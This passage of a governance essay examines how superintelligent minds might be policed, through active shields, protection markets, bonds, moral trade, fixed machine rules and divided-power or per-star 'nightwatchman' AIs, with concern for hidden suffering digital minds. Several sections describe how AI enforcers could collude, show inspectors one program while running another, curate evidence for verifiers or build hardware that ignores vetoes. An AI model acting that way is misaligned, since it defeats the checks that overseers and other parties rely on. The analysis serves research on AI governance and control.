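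All of this assumes that a mind runs the code it shows. A machine could display one program while running another, or switch programs after the inspection. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* gives seL4, the small core of an operating system, as its best example of secure software. seL4 has a formal proof of its security and withstood a staged attack. Even that proof assumes that the mathematical model of the hardware is accurate, so an inspector has to verify the chips as well as the program, which is very hard to do from another star.

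Dafoe and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware and cryptography might help with commitment problems, and list reputation, contracts and delegation as other ways to make promises credible. Two rivals could build a machine together and delegate the decision to it, though the cleverer one might hide a flaw in it. Today's large AI systems pose another difficulty because they consist mostly of learned numbers rather than readable instructions. Millidge thinks AIs may come to read one another's internal states far better than humans read faces. If AIs cannot read one another, a cautious FairBot will find no proofs and defect against many honest partners.

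### Shields that nobody controls

Peterson and colleagues worry that a small laboratory could one day use general-purpose molecular machinery to build terrible weapons. They propose an "active shield", a term from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) for a defence that detects attacks and responds automatically. Its parts would also monitor one another and act against any that malfunctioned.

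Foresight Institute, the organisation behind both works, describes the steps in more detail. Sensors would collect encrypted data on the use of dangerous technologies, and software would search it for warning signs that everyone had agreed on in advance. People would see only those signs, just as a bomb-sniffing dog reveals only whether a bag holds explosives. Robots would then stop any attack. If one part of the shield used force illegitimately, the other parts would combine to shut it down. All parties would help test the shield's open design and switch the shield on at the same moment.

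When many minds police one another, no single mind has to be incorruptible, which answers much of the objection that an arbiter is a single point of failure. If one mind destroys itself, others can take its place. But they can police violence more easily than the misuse of information, because they can see a robot attack somebody but not secretly pass on what it has learned. A system that hides most of what it observes will also struggle to prove that it is not leaking. The US National Security Agency once developed a prototype called ThinThread, which would have decrypted data on individuals only after a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections.

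The parts of the shield could also all fail together. Foresight Institute compares the shield to Ethereum, a blockchain network whose many computers check one another's records. This exposes a computer that falsifies its records, but it cannot catch a mistake in the rules that all the computers apply. Corrupted sensors could also mislead every part of the shield at once.

Switching the shield on might be the most dangerous moment. A party that finished early could deploy its own version first and dominate everybody else, so its rivals would have reason to attack before it could. Neither Peterson and colleagues nor Foresight Institute has a simple answer. Peterson and colleagues also accept that a working shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force", and Foresight Institute admits to a great fear that the shield would itself be "a permanent military takeover". If the shield as a whole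 counts as one decision-making agency, a world under it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. However, someone would have to corrupt many of the shield's parts or find a flaw they share to abuse it, whereas the Sysop depends on the motives of one mind.

Peterson and colleagues also point out that civilisation has survived rivalry between corporations and states, which they regard as superintelligences of a kind. But these institutions work at human speed on many tasks and are made of people, who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues warned that advanced AI could make such people unnecessary, so this history may be weak evidence about rivalry between institutions that no longer need them.

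### A society that learns from its disasters

The shield still aims to stop every catastrophe. Sandberg (2001) gave up on that aim in *Sysops and enlightened despots*. When Atkins challenged another member of the mailing list to name a stable state other than a Sysop or total death, Sandberg joined in, replying that "Stable states are dead states". His alternative was an ever-growing society in what physicists call a self-organised critical state.

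The usual illustration is a pile of sand onto which grains fall one at a time. The slopes steepen until some of the sand slides. Most slides are small and a few are large, and the pile keeps returning to the same condition without anybody adjusting it. In Sandberg's society, disasters strike in a similar way and people develop countermeasures. Because people live in scattered places and in different ways, they are less likely to all share the same weakness to a new threat.

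Millidge describes a process in nature that might produce the countermeasures. When one species does very well, other species gain more by evolving to counter it, and their adaptations reduce its advantage. He likens this to a coalition forming against a would-be ruler, and thinks a similar process could keep many competing AIs in balance.

The main objection is that a disaster could destroy the whole society, just as a slide can occasionally carry away the whole sandpile. A society can learn only from disasters that leave survivors. Sandberg thought it debatable whether any technology could be that devastating, but he did not show that none could. He also admitted that his picture was hard to analyse, and thought this put it at a disadvantage against proposals that are easier to state. Even when a society survives, the first victims are harmed before anyone else can learn from what happened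 to them. If those victims are hidden minds, others may learn nothing.

### Leaving star systems to themselves

Forethought doubts that even a well-informed society could rely on countermeasures once its members live around different stars. In a research note, it argues against "galactic anarchy", in which settlers of each star system govern themselves and answer to nobody. Punishment arrives too late, bystanders avoid the burden of carrying it out, and a single rogue star system can harm everyone.

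One of its examples is a bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Andy stops keeping his side, but Earl keeps his own for two million years before he finds out. With the payoffs used earlier and one-year rounds, the threat of retaliation would deter Andy only if he discounted the future by no more than about one part in three million each year. News of the fraud might take even longer to reach Andy's other partners, so reputation would also work slowly.

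An immortal mind might be that patient. But δ also reflects the chance that Andy's colony will still exist and still want what it wants now, and Forethought expects colonies to drift away from their founders' values. The argument from late punishment is strongest between galaxies and much weaker between neighbouring stars. The nearest star to the Sun is about four light years away, so news would arrive in about four years, and a fleet travelling near light speed could respond in another four. An eight-year delay requires a δ of about 0.92 a year, which is easy for a mind that plans for centuries but far harder for one that lives a million years in each of ours and discounts by its own experience of time.

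The reluctance of bystanders has less to do with distance. Axelrod studied this problem with twenty agents, and a metanorm might help with it. But a metanorm works only if others can see who failed to help, and nobody can see that quickly across millions of light years.

The harms that one system can do to all others depend on different assumptions. Rival settlers might race to claim the universe and burn up stars to make their probes slightly faster. This harm requires a vast unclaimed frontier but no unbeatable weapon, and Forethought is unsure how much waste is physically possible. Triggering false vacuum decay would be as fatal from another galaxy as from nearby, so that part of the case depends almost entirely on whether physics permits such a weapon.

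Mass torture inside a rogue system requires a defence strong enough to keep outsiders from breaking in, but not great distance or an unbeatable weapon. A broad coalition might still overcome a single system, as the previous section noted in discussing Yudkowsky's hell polis. Distance makes that hope much weaker, because the coalition might need thousands or millions of years to gather while the suffering continued.

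Forethought adds that, with enough star systems, some will almost certainly go wrong. It cites billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least a million billion systems. Even if each had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of turning rogue, about a thousand would. This is a strong reason to prevent such harms from inside each system, and Forethought wants a superintelligent nightwatchman on every departing probe. But several local minds that watched one another could also prevent harms from inside. The argument is therefore a strong one against leaving a system without any internal enforcement, but a much weaker one against sharing that enforcement among many minds.

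### Minds that cannot retaliate

The hidden suffering minds cannot leave, strike back or refuse to trade, and reading code would not help them either. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, a program that cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. This improves its score in the game, but it also means that a clever self-interested program will exploit a mind that cannot answer defection with defection.

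The victims therefore need someone else to act for them. *The Evolution of Norms* reserves the term "social norm" for rules that people may punish others for breaking even if the breach did not hurt them. Such a norm could cover the hidden minds if a third party cared about them and could find them. The active shield is poorly suited to finding them. Foresight Institute considers it lucky that nuclear, biological and molecular weapons all involve something physical to observe, but hidden suffering gives no such sign, so the shield would have to inspect computations as well as laboratories.

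Whether anybody would care depends partly on what competition does to values. Many writers fear that AIs competing for resources will lose every value that does not help them win. Millidge replies that human kindness, friendship and anger at cheats arose under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who do not. He thinks competing AIs might develop similar values.

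He says this requires agents with roughly equal power, gains from trade, repeated dealings, good memories, and ways to communicate and catch cheats. They must also lack the computing power to work out the best moment for every betrayal, because otherwise they would not need simple rules such as "do not steal". An agent stronger than any other might still have to cooperate, because a coalition could stop it, unless it were stronger than all the others combined.

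Commenters on the published talk objected that such cooperation need not include the weak. One pointed to what humans have done to the other beings on the planet. Another observed that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from finding friendship useful. An agent that only finds friendship useful will betray its allies as soon as doing so benefits it, and has no reason to protect someone who can offer it nothing.

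These objections do not show that competition destroys concern for the weak. People have campaigned against slavery and passed laws against cruelty to animals, often for victims who could do nothing in return. But people have also built factory farms, and of Millidge's conditions, the hidden minds most obviously fail the first, roughly equal power. Superhuman minds might learn from competition to treat one another well, but concern for anyone weaker would probably have to come from values they already held or from what their builders put into them.

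The balance may not last. Millidge points out that AIs could merge, or could send out exact copies of themselves, whereas a human ruler would have to trust ambitious generals. If joining the largest mind became more attractive than staying outside it, many minds could become one without a war. He hopes that such a mind would need broadly appealing values to attract members. But the hidden minds would have nothing to offer it in exchange for membership, so it would not need to appeal to them.

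## Markets in protection and moral trade

A mind that cannot defend itself could pay someone else to do it. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman (1995) describes a human society with no government, where firms sell protection like any other service. Some firms would install locks and alarms, others would specialize in tracking down offenders, and others would insure clients against losses.

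### A stolen television

In Friedman's example, someone steals his television. A camera that his protection firm, Tannahelp, installed in the living room has photographed Joe Bock carrying the set out the door. Tannahelp asks Joe to return it and add ten dollars for the firm's trouble. Joe denies everything. When Tannahelp says that six large employees will collect the set in the morning, Joe answers that his own firm, Dawn Defense, will protect him.

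If Dawn sends eight men, there will be a fight. Whoever wins, both firms will face heavy costs and may have to pay their staff more for the danger, so a third firm could undercut them. Going to an arbitrator is cheaper. If the arbitrator finds Joe innocent, Tannahelp compensates him and Dawn. If the arbitrator finds him guilty, Dawn lets Tannahelp take the set.

In an established market, the two firms would have agreed on the arbitrator before any theft took place. A murderer who could choose a court after the crime would hold out for a lenient one, but before the crime even most murderers would rather not live under a law that lets others kill them.

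Each pair of firms would also agree on which law their court applies. Suppose one firm's customers would pay an extra $20,000 a year for a court that executes murderers, and the second firm's customers would pay $40,000 for a court that does not. The second firm can pay the first $30,000 to accept its court and raise its rates by $35,000, while the first cuts its rates by $25,000. Each firm makes $5,000, and both sets of customers prefer the result. The law therefore depends on how much people will pay rather than how many hold each view. Friedman expects this to favour freedom, because people usually lose more from an oppressive law than its supporters gain.

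The market also makes firms pay for both kinds of error. A firm that insures its clients pays for every violation it misses. A firm that arrests the wrong person is liable for the harm, as any private citizen would be. American law, as Friedman describes it, excuses the state if the police had some reason for suspicion. Both kinds of payment depend on victims being able to complain.

### One dominant firm or a cartel

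Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that competition between protection agencies would tend to leave one dominant agency in each territory. If one agency usually wins its fights, the losers' clients will join it. If each agency wins near its own base, people will move or switch until each area has a single agency. If the agencies are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and set up a common court, which puts all their clients under one legal system. Protection differs from goods such as cars in that a second-best agency is little use in a dispute with a client of the best. Nozick thought the dominant agency would stop outsiders from using unreliable methods of justice on its clients, and would owe them protection in return. A minimal state would then exist without anyone planning it.

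Friedman had already answered part of this in his book. The first edition came out in 1973, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2015) describes the later updates as minor. He argued that a firm that settles disputes in battle loses its clients even if it wins, because they do not want their front yards turned into battlefields, and without clients it cannot pay its troops. He made the same point about governments. If everyone lived in a house trailer and the president of France announced conscription and new military taxes, almost the whole population would be gone by the next morning. Clients of a protection firm could leave as easily without moving house.

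Friedman took collusion more seriously. The firms would hold much of the society's armed force and might combine to form a government. He thought business managers were less hungry for power than politicians and officers, and that the risk also depended on the number of firms. Two or three might conspire, but if there were 10,000, the customers of any firm that began to act like a government would hire others to protect them. He guessed the number would be closer to 10,000, because a police force serving a million people already seemed far too big to be efficient.

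*Law as a Public Good* (Cowen, 1992) argues that protection firms can be expected to collude even when there are many of them. As summarised in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan, 1993), the argument is that protection is a network industry, in which competitors must cooperate to have anything to sell. Shoppers do not care whether a supermarket is on good terms with its rivals, but nobody wants a protection firm whose decisions the other firms ignore. A network that can expel outlaws can also expel firms that cut prices or refuse to join a cartel. The firms could then divide up the territory and start collecting taxes.

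Friedman replied in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). According to Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994), Friedman held that other firms need not attack outlaw firms, because a firm that must settle its disputes by violence will go out of business anyway. Cowen asked what would stop such a firm from winning customers by promising never to hand over the guilty. One answer is that the promise would attract professional criminals, who are expensive clients because they constantly provoke disputes with other firms. Cowen also thought Friedman should have counted final authorities rather than firms. A country can have thousands of police forces but very few final authorities, and Cowen expected the same of a protection network.

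Caplan's best objection is that a firm protects itself by refusing to deal with thieves, but gives up a profitable trade for the benefit of the whole industry if it refuses to deal with a price-cutter. Firms would therefore expel thieves without encouragement, but each would rather leave punishing price-cutters to others. The same reluctance to punish that undermined the norm in Axelrod's simulation would here protect customers from a cartel.

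A network can overcome this reluctance only if its members badly need to belong. A bank cannot easily launch a credit card without joining a network such as Visa, but a tenured professor can ignore a threat of expulsion from a professional association. Caplan thought protection firms' need for a network would be fairly weak, because most crime is local, the cases are few and varied, and firms can also earn money by patrolling streets and guarding buildings.

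Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, accepted much of what Friedman and Caplan said but agreed with Cowen about the danger of collusion. He argued that the rewards of collusion are so large, and the possible harm so great, that even a small chance of it would put most people off a fully private system. He proposed private police, private courts and a free choice of law, under a central government that would only prevent cartels and repel invaders. He thought public opinion might hold the government to those two tasks. His proposal keeps most of the market but brings back a supreme enforcer.

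### When the firms are superintelligences

Friedman's argument only works if firms depend on their customers' money. A superintelligence that owned mines, factories and robots could keep an army even if every customer left. If it were also much stronger than its rivals, it could win battles with few losses and would have little reason to go to arbitration. Nozick's argument becomes stronger as the gap in ability grows, since the second-cleverest protector may offer almost no protection against the cleverest.

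The estimate of 10,000 firms was based on experience with human police forces, which become unwieldy as they grow. Software that protects one client can protect a million more for the price of the extra computers, so a few firms might serve everyone. Even with 10,000 firms, there might be very few independent authorities if the firms all ran copies of the same two or three minds.

Some of Caplan's reasons also weaken, because digital crime need not be local and fast minds could watch one another's prices closely enough to catch anyone who undercut a cartel. But his alternative to a network, a separate agreement between each pair of firms, would become much easier. Ten thousand firms would need about 50 million such agreements, which would be impractical for human lawyers but perhaps routine for software. Without a central network, no firm would have to fear expulsion.

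Friedman's market looks most plausible when there are many firms with similar abilities and different designs, all of which need their customers. If one firm became far more capable than the others, it would probably become a central arbiter.

### Could EarthWeb enforce its decisions?

A market could also make the decisions and leave enforcement to a machine. In September 2000, Alex Bokov defended such a scheme, named EarthWeb after a novel by Marc Stiegler, in which people around the world would reach collective decisions through markets and reputations. Bokov thought EarthWeb would be easier to build than a Sysop, would be friendly to human goals by definition, and might be enough to prevent a technological disaster.

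Yudkowsky had objected that the EarthWeb's decisions would be harder to enforce than a Sysop's. Bokov could not see why, since in either scheme a layer of software he called the MatterOS would control molecular machinery and enforce decisions, whoever gave it orders. Yudkowsky replied that the MatterOS would itself have to be superintelligent. Programmers could not even secure the "sandboxes" that confine Java programs, he argued, so somebody would soon break into a MatterOS designed by humans, or write a superintelligence that took over. He also would not trust any group of humans with so much power, however kind they were, and he expected an early EarthWeb to consist of six billion people shouting their prejudices.

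Samantha Atkins (not Yudkowsky's colleague Brian Atkins) pointed out that EarthWeb could include software agents as well as people and leave the fastest decisions to the agents. She thought Yudkowsky's confidence in an AI was no better founded than confidence in EarthWeb, because the AI's builders would know only what they had initially put into it.

Bokov was right that one body can decide and another enforce. But minds stronger than the enforcement layer can break it, whether a market or a Sysop directs it. If the layer is stronger than all the minds it governs, the market rules only as long as the layer chooses to obey it. EarthWeb then needs an enforcer with trustworthy motives, just as the Sysop scheme does.

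### Bonds

A simpler market device is a bond, a sum that a party deposits in advance and forfeits if a court finds that it broke a rule. Let *B* be the bond and *g* the gain from a violation. Violators lose the bond with probability *p*, and innocent parties lose it by mistake with probability *q*. A violator expects *g* − *pB* and an innocent party expects −*qB*, so obeying the rule pays better when

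(*p* − *q*)*B* > *g*.

If the gain is 100, *p* is 0.25 and *q* is 0.01, the bond must exceed about 417. An innocent party then expects to lose about 4.

With the smallest bond that deters violations, an innocent party expects to lose *g*/(*p*/*q* − 1). For a given *g*, this loss depends only on how many times more likely the guilty are to lose their bonds than the innocent. If *p* fell to 0.02 and *q* stayed at 0.01, the bond would have to exceed 10,000 and each innocent party would expect to lose 100, as much as a violation is worth. If *p* were no larger than *q*, no bond would deter anyone.

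An enforcer that rarely catches offenders can still use bonds if it almost never penalizes the innocent. With *p* at one in a thousand and *q* at one in a hundred thousand, the bond must be about 101,000, but the innocent expect to lose only about 1. Hidden suffering minds may be such a case. An offender might be unable to pay a fine that large, whereas the court already holds the bond. But only the rich could afford to post it, so the rule would shut everyone else out of the business of running minds.

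When a bond deters every violator, all the parties who forfeit one are innocent. In the first example, a thousand honest parties would together lose about ten bonds of 417 each. They could insure against this for about 4 each, but the insurer would have to refuse to pay the guilty, so it would need to distinguish them from the innocent better than the court did. Whoever keeps the forfeited money also profits from wrongful sanctions. Destroying the money would remove this incentive, but also any reward for finding a real breach.

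### Paying for better conduct

Bonds require agreement on what counts as a breach. People who disagree about morality may still be able to trade. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses exchanges that each side thinks improve the world, or its own position, by its own standards. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob starts recycling in exchange for Annie no longer dropping litter.

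Moral trade might end practices that some people abhor and others hardly care about. Suppose an owner earns 10 by running miserable digital workers and would earn 9 by running contented ones. Anyone willing to pay slightly more than 1 could end the misery, though the price could be far higher if the owner values the cruelty itself. Forethought thinks a minority that cares about digital minds could greatly improve their welfare this way, provided that the improvement is cheap for everybody else. It also expects superintelligent negotiators to find many more such bargains and write contracts that nobody can break, though a contract between distant stars would still need a local enforcer.

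According to Ord, the buyer must be able to trust that the seller will do what it promised and would not have done it anyway. Hidden computation makes it very hard to check whether the seller has kept its promise, so moral trade still has the problem of detection.

Another problem with paying to end a wrong is that the money goes to the wrongdoer. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Parliament imposed that settlement, but a voluntary trade would also have paid the owners. Paying may be better than letting the practice continue, but it is worse than an enforceable ban.

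### Harm for sale

If people will pay to stop cruelty, others can start being cruel to get paid. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he does not value. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Alice may look just like someone who has always run a cruel farm and would accept money to close it, so a buyer who pays everyone who offers to stop will attract people like her. Digital minds would make such threats easier to carry out on a huge scale, because a single victim could be copied a million times.

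Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, works out how much damage threats could do. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can. If bad things count exactly as much as good things, the future loses two percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources would have produced and one for the harm. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good the other 99 per cent can do. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to those who do.

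A victim of extortion can try to commit to never paying. If everyone believes the commitment, nobody has a motive to make threats, but if somebody carries out a threat anyway, the animals or digital minds suffer. A law against threats would be better, and Forethought notes that most legal systems already punish threats of violence. But it doubts that anyone can draw a precise line between threats that should be illegal and acceptable requests. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her how sad he will be without it, even if that distresses her. Forethought is also unsure that groups with very different values would all accept a law that reliably stopped harmful threats, or that such a law would last.

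Banning torture outright avoids part of this difficulty. If an enforcer can prevent the torture, nobody has to pay to stop it. Moral trade is then most useful where a society cannot agree on a rule.

### Minds with nothing to spend

Friedman thought the poor would do better under private protection than under the police. He estimated that a market could supply for about $20 a year what government supplied for $40, and that many people in poor neighbourhoods lost more than that to thieves. But this argument does not apply to people who have no money at all.

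Humans might end up in that position. Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to have little or no economic value once machines surpass them, while the returns on capital become enormous. Because most people own little capital, Peterson and colleagues favour Inheritance Day, a proposal from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. On a chosen day, every living human would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, as permanent property they could sell. This would take nothing from existing owners and would avoid a wasteful race to occupy space first. Trusts would hold most of each share and release it slowly, because hardly anybody has experience managing such wealth. Nobody has yet worked out what an equal share of space would be, since people would value the same star system differently.

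Inheritance Day happens only once, so that people cannot gain by having more children. Anyone born later, including a digital mind created the next morning, starts with nothing and depends on what earlier owners choose to give. Yudkowsky's plan for the Solar System would at least have required anyone who created a mind to give it some matter and computing power.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that capable AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, mainly because this would make humans safer. Without such rights, humans and AIs with different goals may be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each has reason to disable the other first. If AIs can own what they earn, both sides stand to lose future trade by attacking.

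This bargain depends on each side continuing to have something the other wants. If Peterson and colleagues are right about human skills, humans would eventually need capital to keep their side of the bargain attractive. The AIs would also have to believe that human courts will honour their contracts. Even then, contract and property rights mainly help an AI that can offer its work elsewhere and reach a court. An owner who controls everything an AI sees and every message it sends can prevent it from earning wages or filing a lawsuit.

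Forethought also warns that designers could build digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. Their servitude might still be wrong, but they would not hire a protector even if they had the money.

Friedman's reason for expecting good laws also fails here. Murderers want a law against murder because somebody might murder them. An owner who keeps digital minds in misery knows that he will never be one of them, and he will pay to keep the practice legal. The victims would pay far more to end it, but they cannot bid.

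Someone other than the victims has to pay to find hidden minds that are being abused. Concerned customers could ask their protection firms to search, but each would prefer that others bear the cost. A bounty might work better. The law could give every abused mind a claim for damages, paid from the owner's bond, and let whoever finds the mind pursue that claim for a share, much as a weak victim in medieval Iceland could hand his case to a stronger man. Hunters would then look for victims out of self-interest, though some might plant a suffering mind on a stranger's computer and claim the reward for finding it. The scheme would not reach owners who refused to post a bond, unless someone could force them to. A levy on all computing could pay for inspections instead, but only an authority that nobody can opt out of could collect it.

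## Fixed rules, divided powers and local enforcers

People would have less to fear from an authority they cannot opt out of if its powers were limited. Constitutional arrangements try to limit them with rules fixed in advance. In the most extreme version, the enforcer has no decisions to make.

### Rules that run by themselves

In *Nanarchy*, the computer scientist Mark Miller (2001) describes a society in which microscopic machines or robots govern and enforce the law automatically, outside the inhabitants' control. His definition comes from a glossary of transhumanist terms that Sandberg compiled. People would usually set up a nanarchy on purpose, for security or to prevent accidents. The machines enforce certain policies and stop anyone who tries to overthrow them or to reprogram them outside "allowed channels".

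Worley, who objected to the Sysop in the name of liberty, had a similar idea called the Unix scenario. In Unix, a family of operating systems, every file has an owner and a record of who may read, change or run it. The core of the system mechanically checks that record whenever a program tries to use the file. An account called root can override the checks, and on an ordinary computer a person can log in as root. In Worley's scenario, as Yudkowsky described it in December 2001, root is not a conscious process.

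Yudkowsky thought this difference mattered mainly because of how people react to it. He wrote that people have a phobia of minds, which is justified for human minds but which they wrongly extend to all minds. They see definite physical rules in the Unix scenario and feel safe, but they see the Sysop as a tribal chief who will boss them around. He then imagined a world where nobody can hurt anybody without consent, and asked what difference the explanation makes "except to human psychology." A Sysop might predict that an act would violate someone's will, the low-level rules of the Unix scenario might not permit the physical interaction, or the first friendly superintelligence might have quietly adjusted the laws of physics long ago.

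Whether a Sysop or a set of low-level rules provides the protection makes no difference to a person whom the system protects correctly, but the two would have to apply different tests. A surgeon and a torturer may make the same cut, and only consent separates them. A rule about physical interactions would treat both cuts alike unless something in the system could recognise consent and detect when somebody had obtained it by threats or engineered it into the victim, which takes judgment. Yudkowsky called the Unix scenario less plausible without giving a reason in that message, and this need for judgment may be one.

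The hidden suffering minds are even harder for such a system to protect. File permissions protect an owner from other users, and a permission system treats the hidden minds as the owner's files. They would be safe only if each had its own account, so something would have to detect each new mind. A mechanical rule could use a stand-in for minds, such as program size, and block every large program that has not passed an inspection. That would stop many harmless weather simulations and miss any mind below the size limit.

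Removing discretion does prevent one kind of abuse. Nobody can bribe, threaten or flatter a permission check, and it has no ambitions. Because it can only apply a published rule, people can know in advance what it will do, and it comes closer than a kindly Sysop to Pettit's standard of freedom.

Fixed rules enforced by machines also remove mercy, appeal and repair. Suppose the machines block every laser pointed at a neighbour's house, and only a laser could break up a falling rock before it hits the roof. A human officer would let someone fire, but the machines would block the shot. If they shut down the theatre of contented digital actors by mistake, its owner would have no one to appeal to, and they would shut it down again the next day for the same reason. If somebody found a gap in the rules, as someone did in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund run by code, the machines would let people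 exploit it every time. Superhuman subjects would presumably find such gaps much faster than people do.

Miller's allowed channels are meant to permit repairs, but they also bring discretion back. Whoever controls the channel governs the society, and can do so without appearing to. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a present-day case in which a user may soon run a powerful AI agent on a home laptop, but the agent will follow permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise. The article compares AI companies to the East India Company, a private firm that taxed, policed and judged millions of people before the British Crown stepped in. In a nanarchy, a private revision of the rules could be an abuse of power that the inhabitants mistook for a natural event.

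### Separate minds for separate powers

Human constitutions usually leave officials some discretion and divide it among them. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay on keeping the peace when artificial superintelligence (ASI) is new, suggests that people could do the same with machines. Nozick popularised the idea of the night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft, preserves its monopoly of force and does nothing else. The essay proposes that an ASI do this job among countries. The ASI would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences, but leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell the Russians that they could not succeed. If they went ahead anyway, it would destroy their weapons without injuring anyone.

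In one variant, one system decides what to do, a second checks that the action is within the mandate, and a third carries it out. The major powers would agree on the mandate beforehand.

If separate systems decide, verify and act, each party can block a raid but none can carry one out alone. Suppose the powers may pass only general rules, such as one that opens every large computer to inspection. They can repeal that rule, but they cannot order a raid on an owner they dislike. The deciding system chooses whether to propose a raid, the verifying system can veto it for lack of evidence, and the acting system can refuse to carry it out. The verifying system cannot start a raid, and the acting system cannot choose a target. An abuser would therefore have to corrupt several minds, and several minds would have to miss an honest mistake before it hurt anybody.

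Every veto also gives a guilty owner another chance to escape, because a single wrongful refusal leaves the hidden minds where they are. A society could adjust by requiring fewer approvals for actions that do little harm. For example, any one branch might be able to order a visit from the inspector who forgets what it saw, while shutting down a computer would require every branch to agree.

James Madison, defending the proposed United States Constitution in 1788, wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He expected officials to resist encroachment to protect the power of their own office. Yudkowsky hoped to build minds without such ambition. A judging machine that lacked it might hand its work to the executive if that seemed efficient. Designers would have to replace ambition with a firm disposition to refuse anything outside the rules, and get this right in every branch.

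Separate branches may also collude. Three copies of one model could do so without communicating, because each could work out what the others would conclude. Minds of different designs could use the method behind FairBot to prove from each other's code that they will cooperate in a conspiracy. Hiding the branches' code from one another would prevent such proofs, but would also make it harder for an honest branch to discover that another had gone wrong.

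A branch that is much cleverer than the others can get around them without allies. The deciding system gathers the evidence, so it can choose what the verifier sees. The acting system controls the weapons, so it can ignore a veto unless its hardware needs the verifier's approval to work. A sufficiently clever system might build hardware without this requirement. Human presidents who defy a court still need soldiers and clerks to cooperate, a check that Davidson and colleagues expect AI to remove.

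Checking can be easier than doing, which helps a weaker verifier. A short program can verify a mathematical proof it could never have found. If every proposed action came with a proof that it lay within the mandate, the verifier could be simple. But nobody knows how to write such a proof for most questions a court faces, such as whether troops near a border are there for an exercise or an invasion.

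The night-watchman essay expects the system to keep improving itself so that it can safely let other AIs become more capable too. The three branches would therefore also have to improve at the same pace, since the first to pull ahead could dominate the others.

If the United States and China could not agree on one system, the essay suggests, each could build its own, with the Chinese system overseeing the United States and its allies and the American system overseeing everyone else. The essay leaves open what would happen if the American system tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tried to stop the American one. Either some party can settle that dispute and therefore holds the final power, or the two systems are rivals policing each other.

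Interpreting the mandate raises similar problems. The essay considers a court of humans, AIs or humans with AI advisers, as well as instructions that would let the superintelligence settle ambiguities itself, perhaps by simulating what an agreed panel of people would decide. The second method would again have one mind both interpret the mandate and carry it out, and the simulated panel might be conscious. A commenter on the essay doubted that better judges would help much, because powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges even when they could have found them.

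### A nightwatchman in every star system

Divided powers on Earth would not govern a colony around another star. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on space mentions in passing that every probe sent to colonise another star system might carry a "nightwatchman ASI" to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. In August 2026 Forethought developed this remark into a design in which the nightwatchman would enforce respect for property and also prohibit destroying the universe and creating astronomical amounts of suffering.

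A local enforcer's power rests on always being the strongest party in its star system. It monitors industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences, and makes sure that each new superintelligence is either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it. It audits how people use computers and other resources. It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself, and it blocks launches that break rules against racing. If every copy does its job, the code reaches each new colony with the colonists, and nobody has to send a fleet later to enforce it.

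The chain has to start with the first dangerous probe. Forethought would exempt slow probes that cannot replicate themselves, but warns that a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that set out later. Colonists might therefore have to wait while people settle on the nightwatchman's design. Some waiting would be useful anyway, because people would learn more about which weapons are physically possible.

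Colonists who trade across great distances could ask the nightwatchmen to enforce their contracts. In the bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda, Andy's local nightwatchman could check what his computers were running and make him keep his word from the first day. Earl would not have to wait two million years for news of a breach. He would be relying on a machine he could not observe, but he would already know its design. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens, though Forethought puts a "maybe" beside this power.

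Colonists would otherwise govern themselves. Forethought wants enforcement to target only very serious harms, and would let the code set different levels of surveillance for different offences. A few people evading galactic taxes would do little harm, but surveillance against false vacuum decay would have to be extremely reliable because a single failure could end civilization.

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. This expected number is the number of star systems multiplied by the average chance that a nightwatchman ever fails, so with a million billion systems, that chance must be well under one in a million billion. Forethought accepts that nobody can achieve this today, but hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will eventually make it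 possible. Building all the nightwatchmen alike exposes every colony to the same bug, but varying their designs makes it more likely that at least one has a flaw.

The nightwatchmen might eventually be able to switch themselves off. Once people have settled every star system they can reach, and the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of contact, a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to another. On some plausible views of cosmology, most lives would come after that point, so only a small fraction of all people would ever live under surveillance. Forethought admits that switching the nightwatchmen off would do nothing about suffering. Minds whose owners keep them in misery would lose their protection at the start of the longest period of history.

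Even before then, the nightwatchman might not help the victims in a private computer. The suffering that Forethought wants to prevent is many orders of magnitude worse than today's factory farming, which involves tens of billions of animals a year. A few million tortured minds would probably fall below that threshold. An audit of computing might well reveal them, but the nightwatchman would have no duty to act. Lowering the threshold would protect them, but would also require closer surveillance of everyone and more judgments about which minds suffer.

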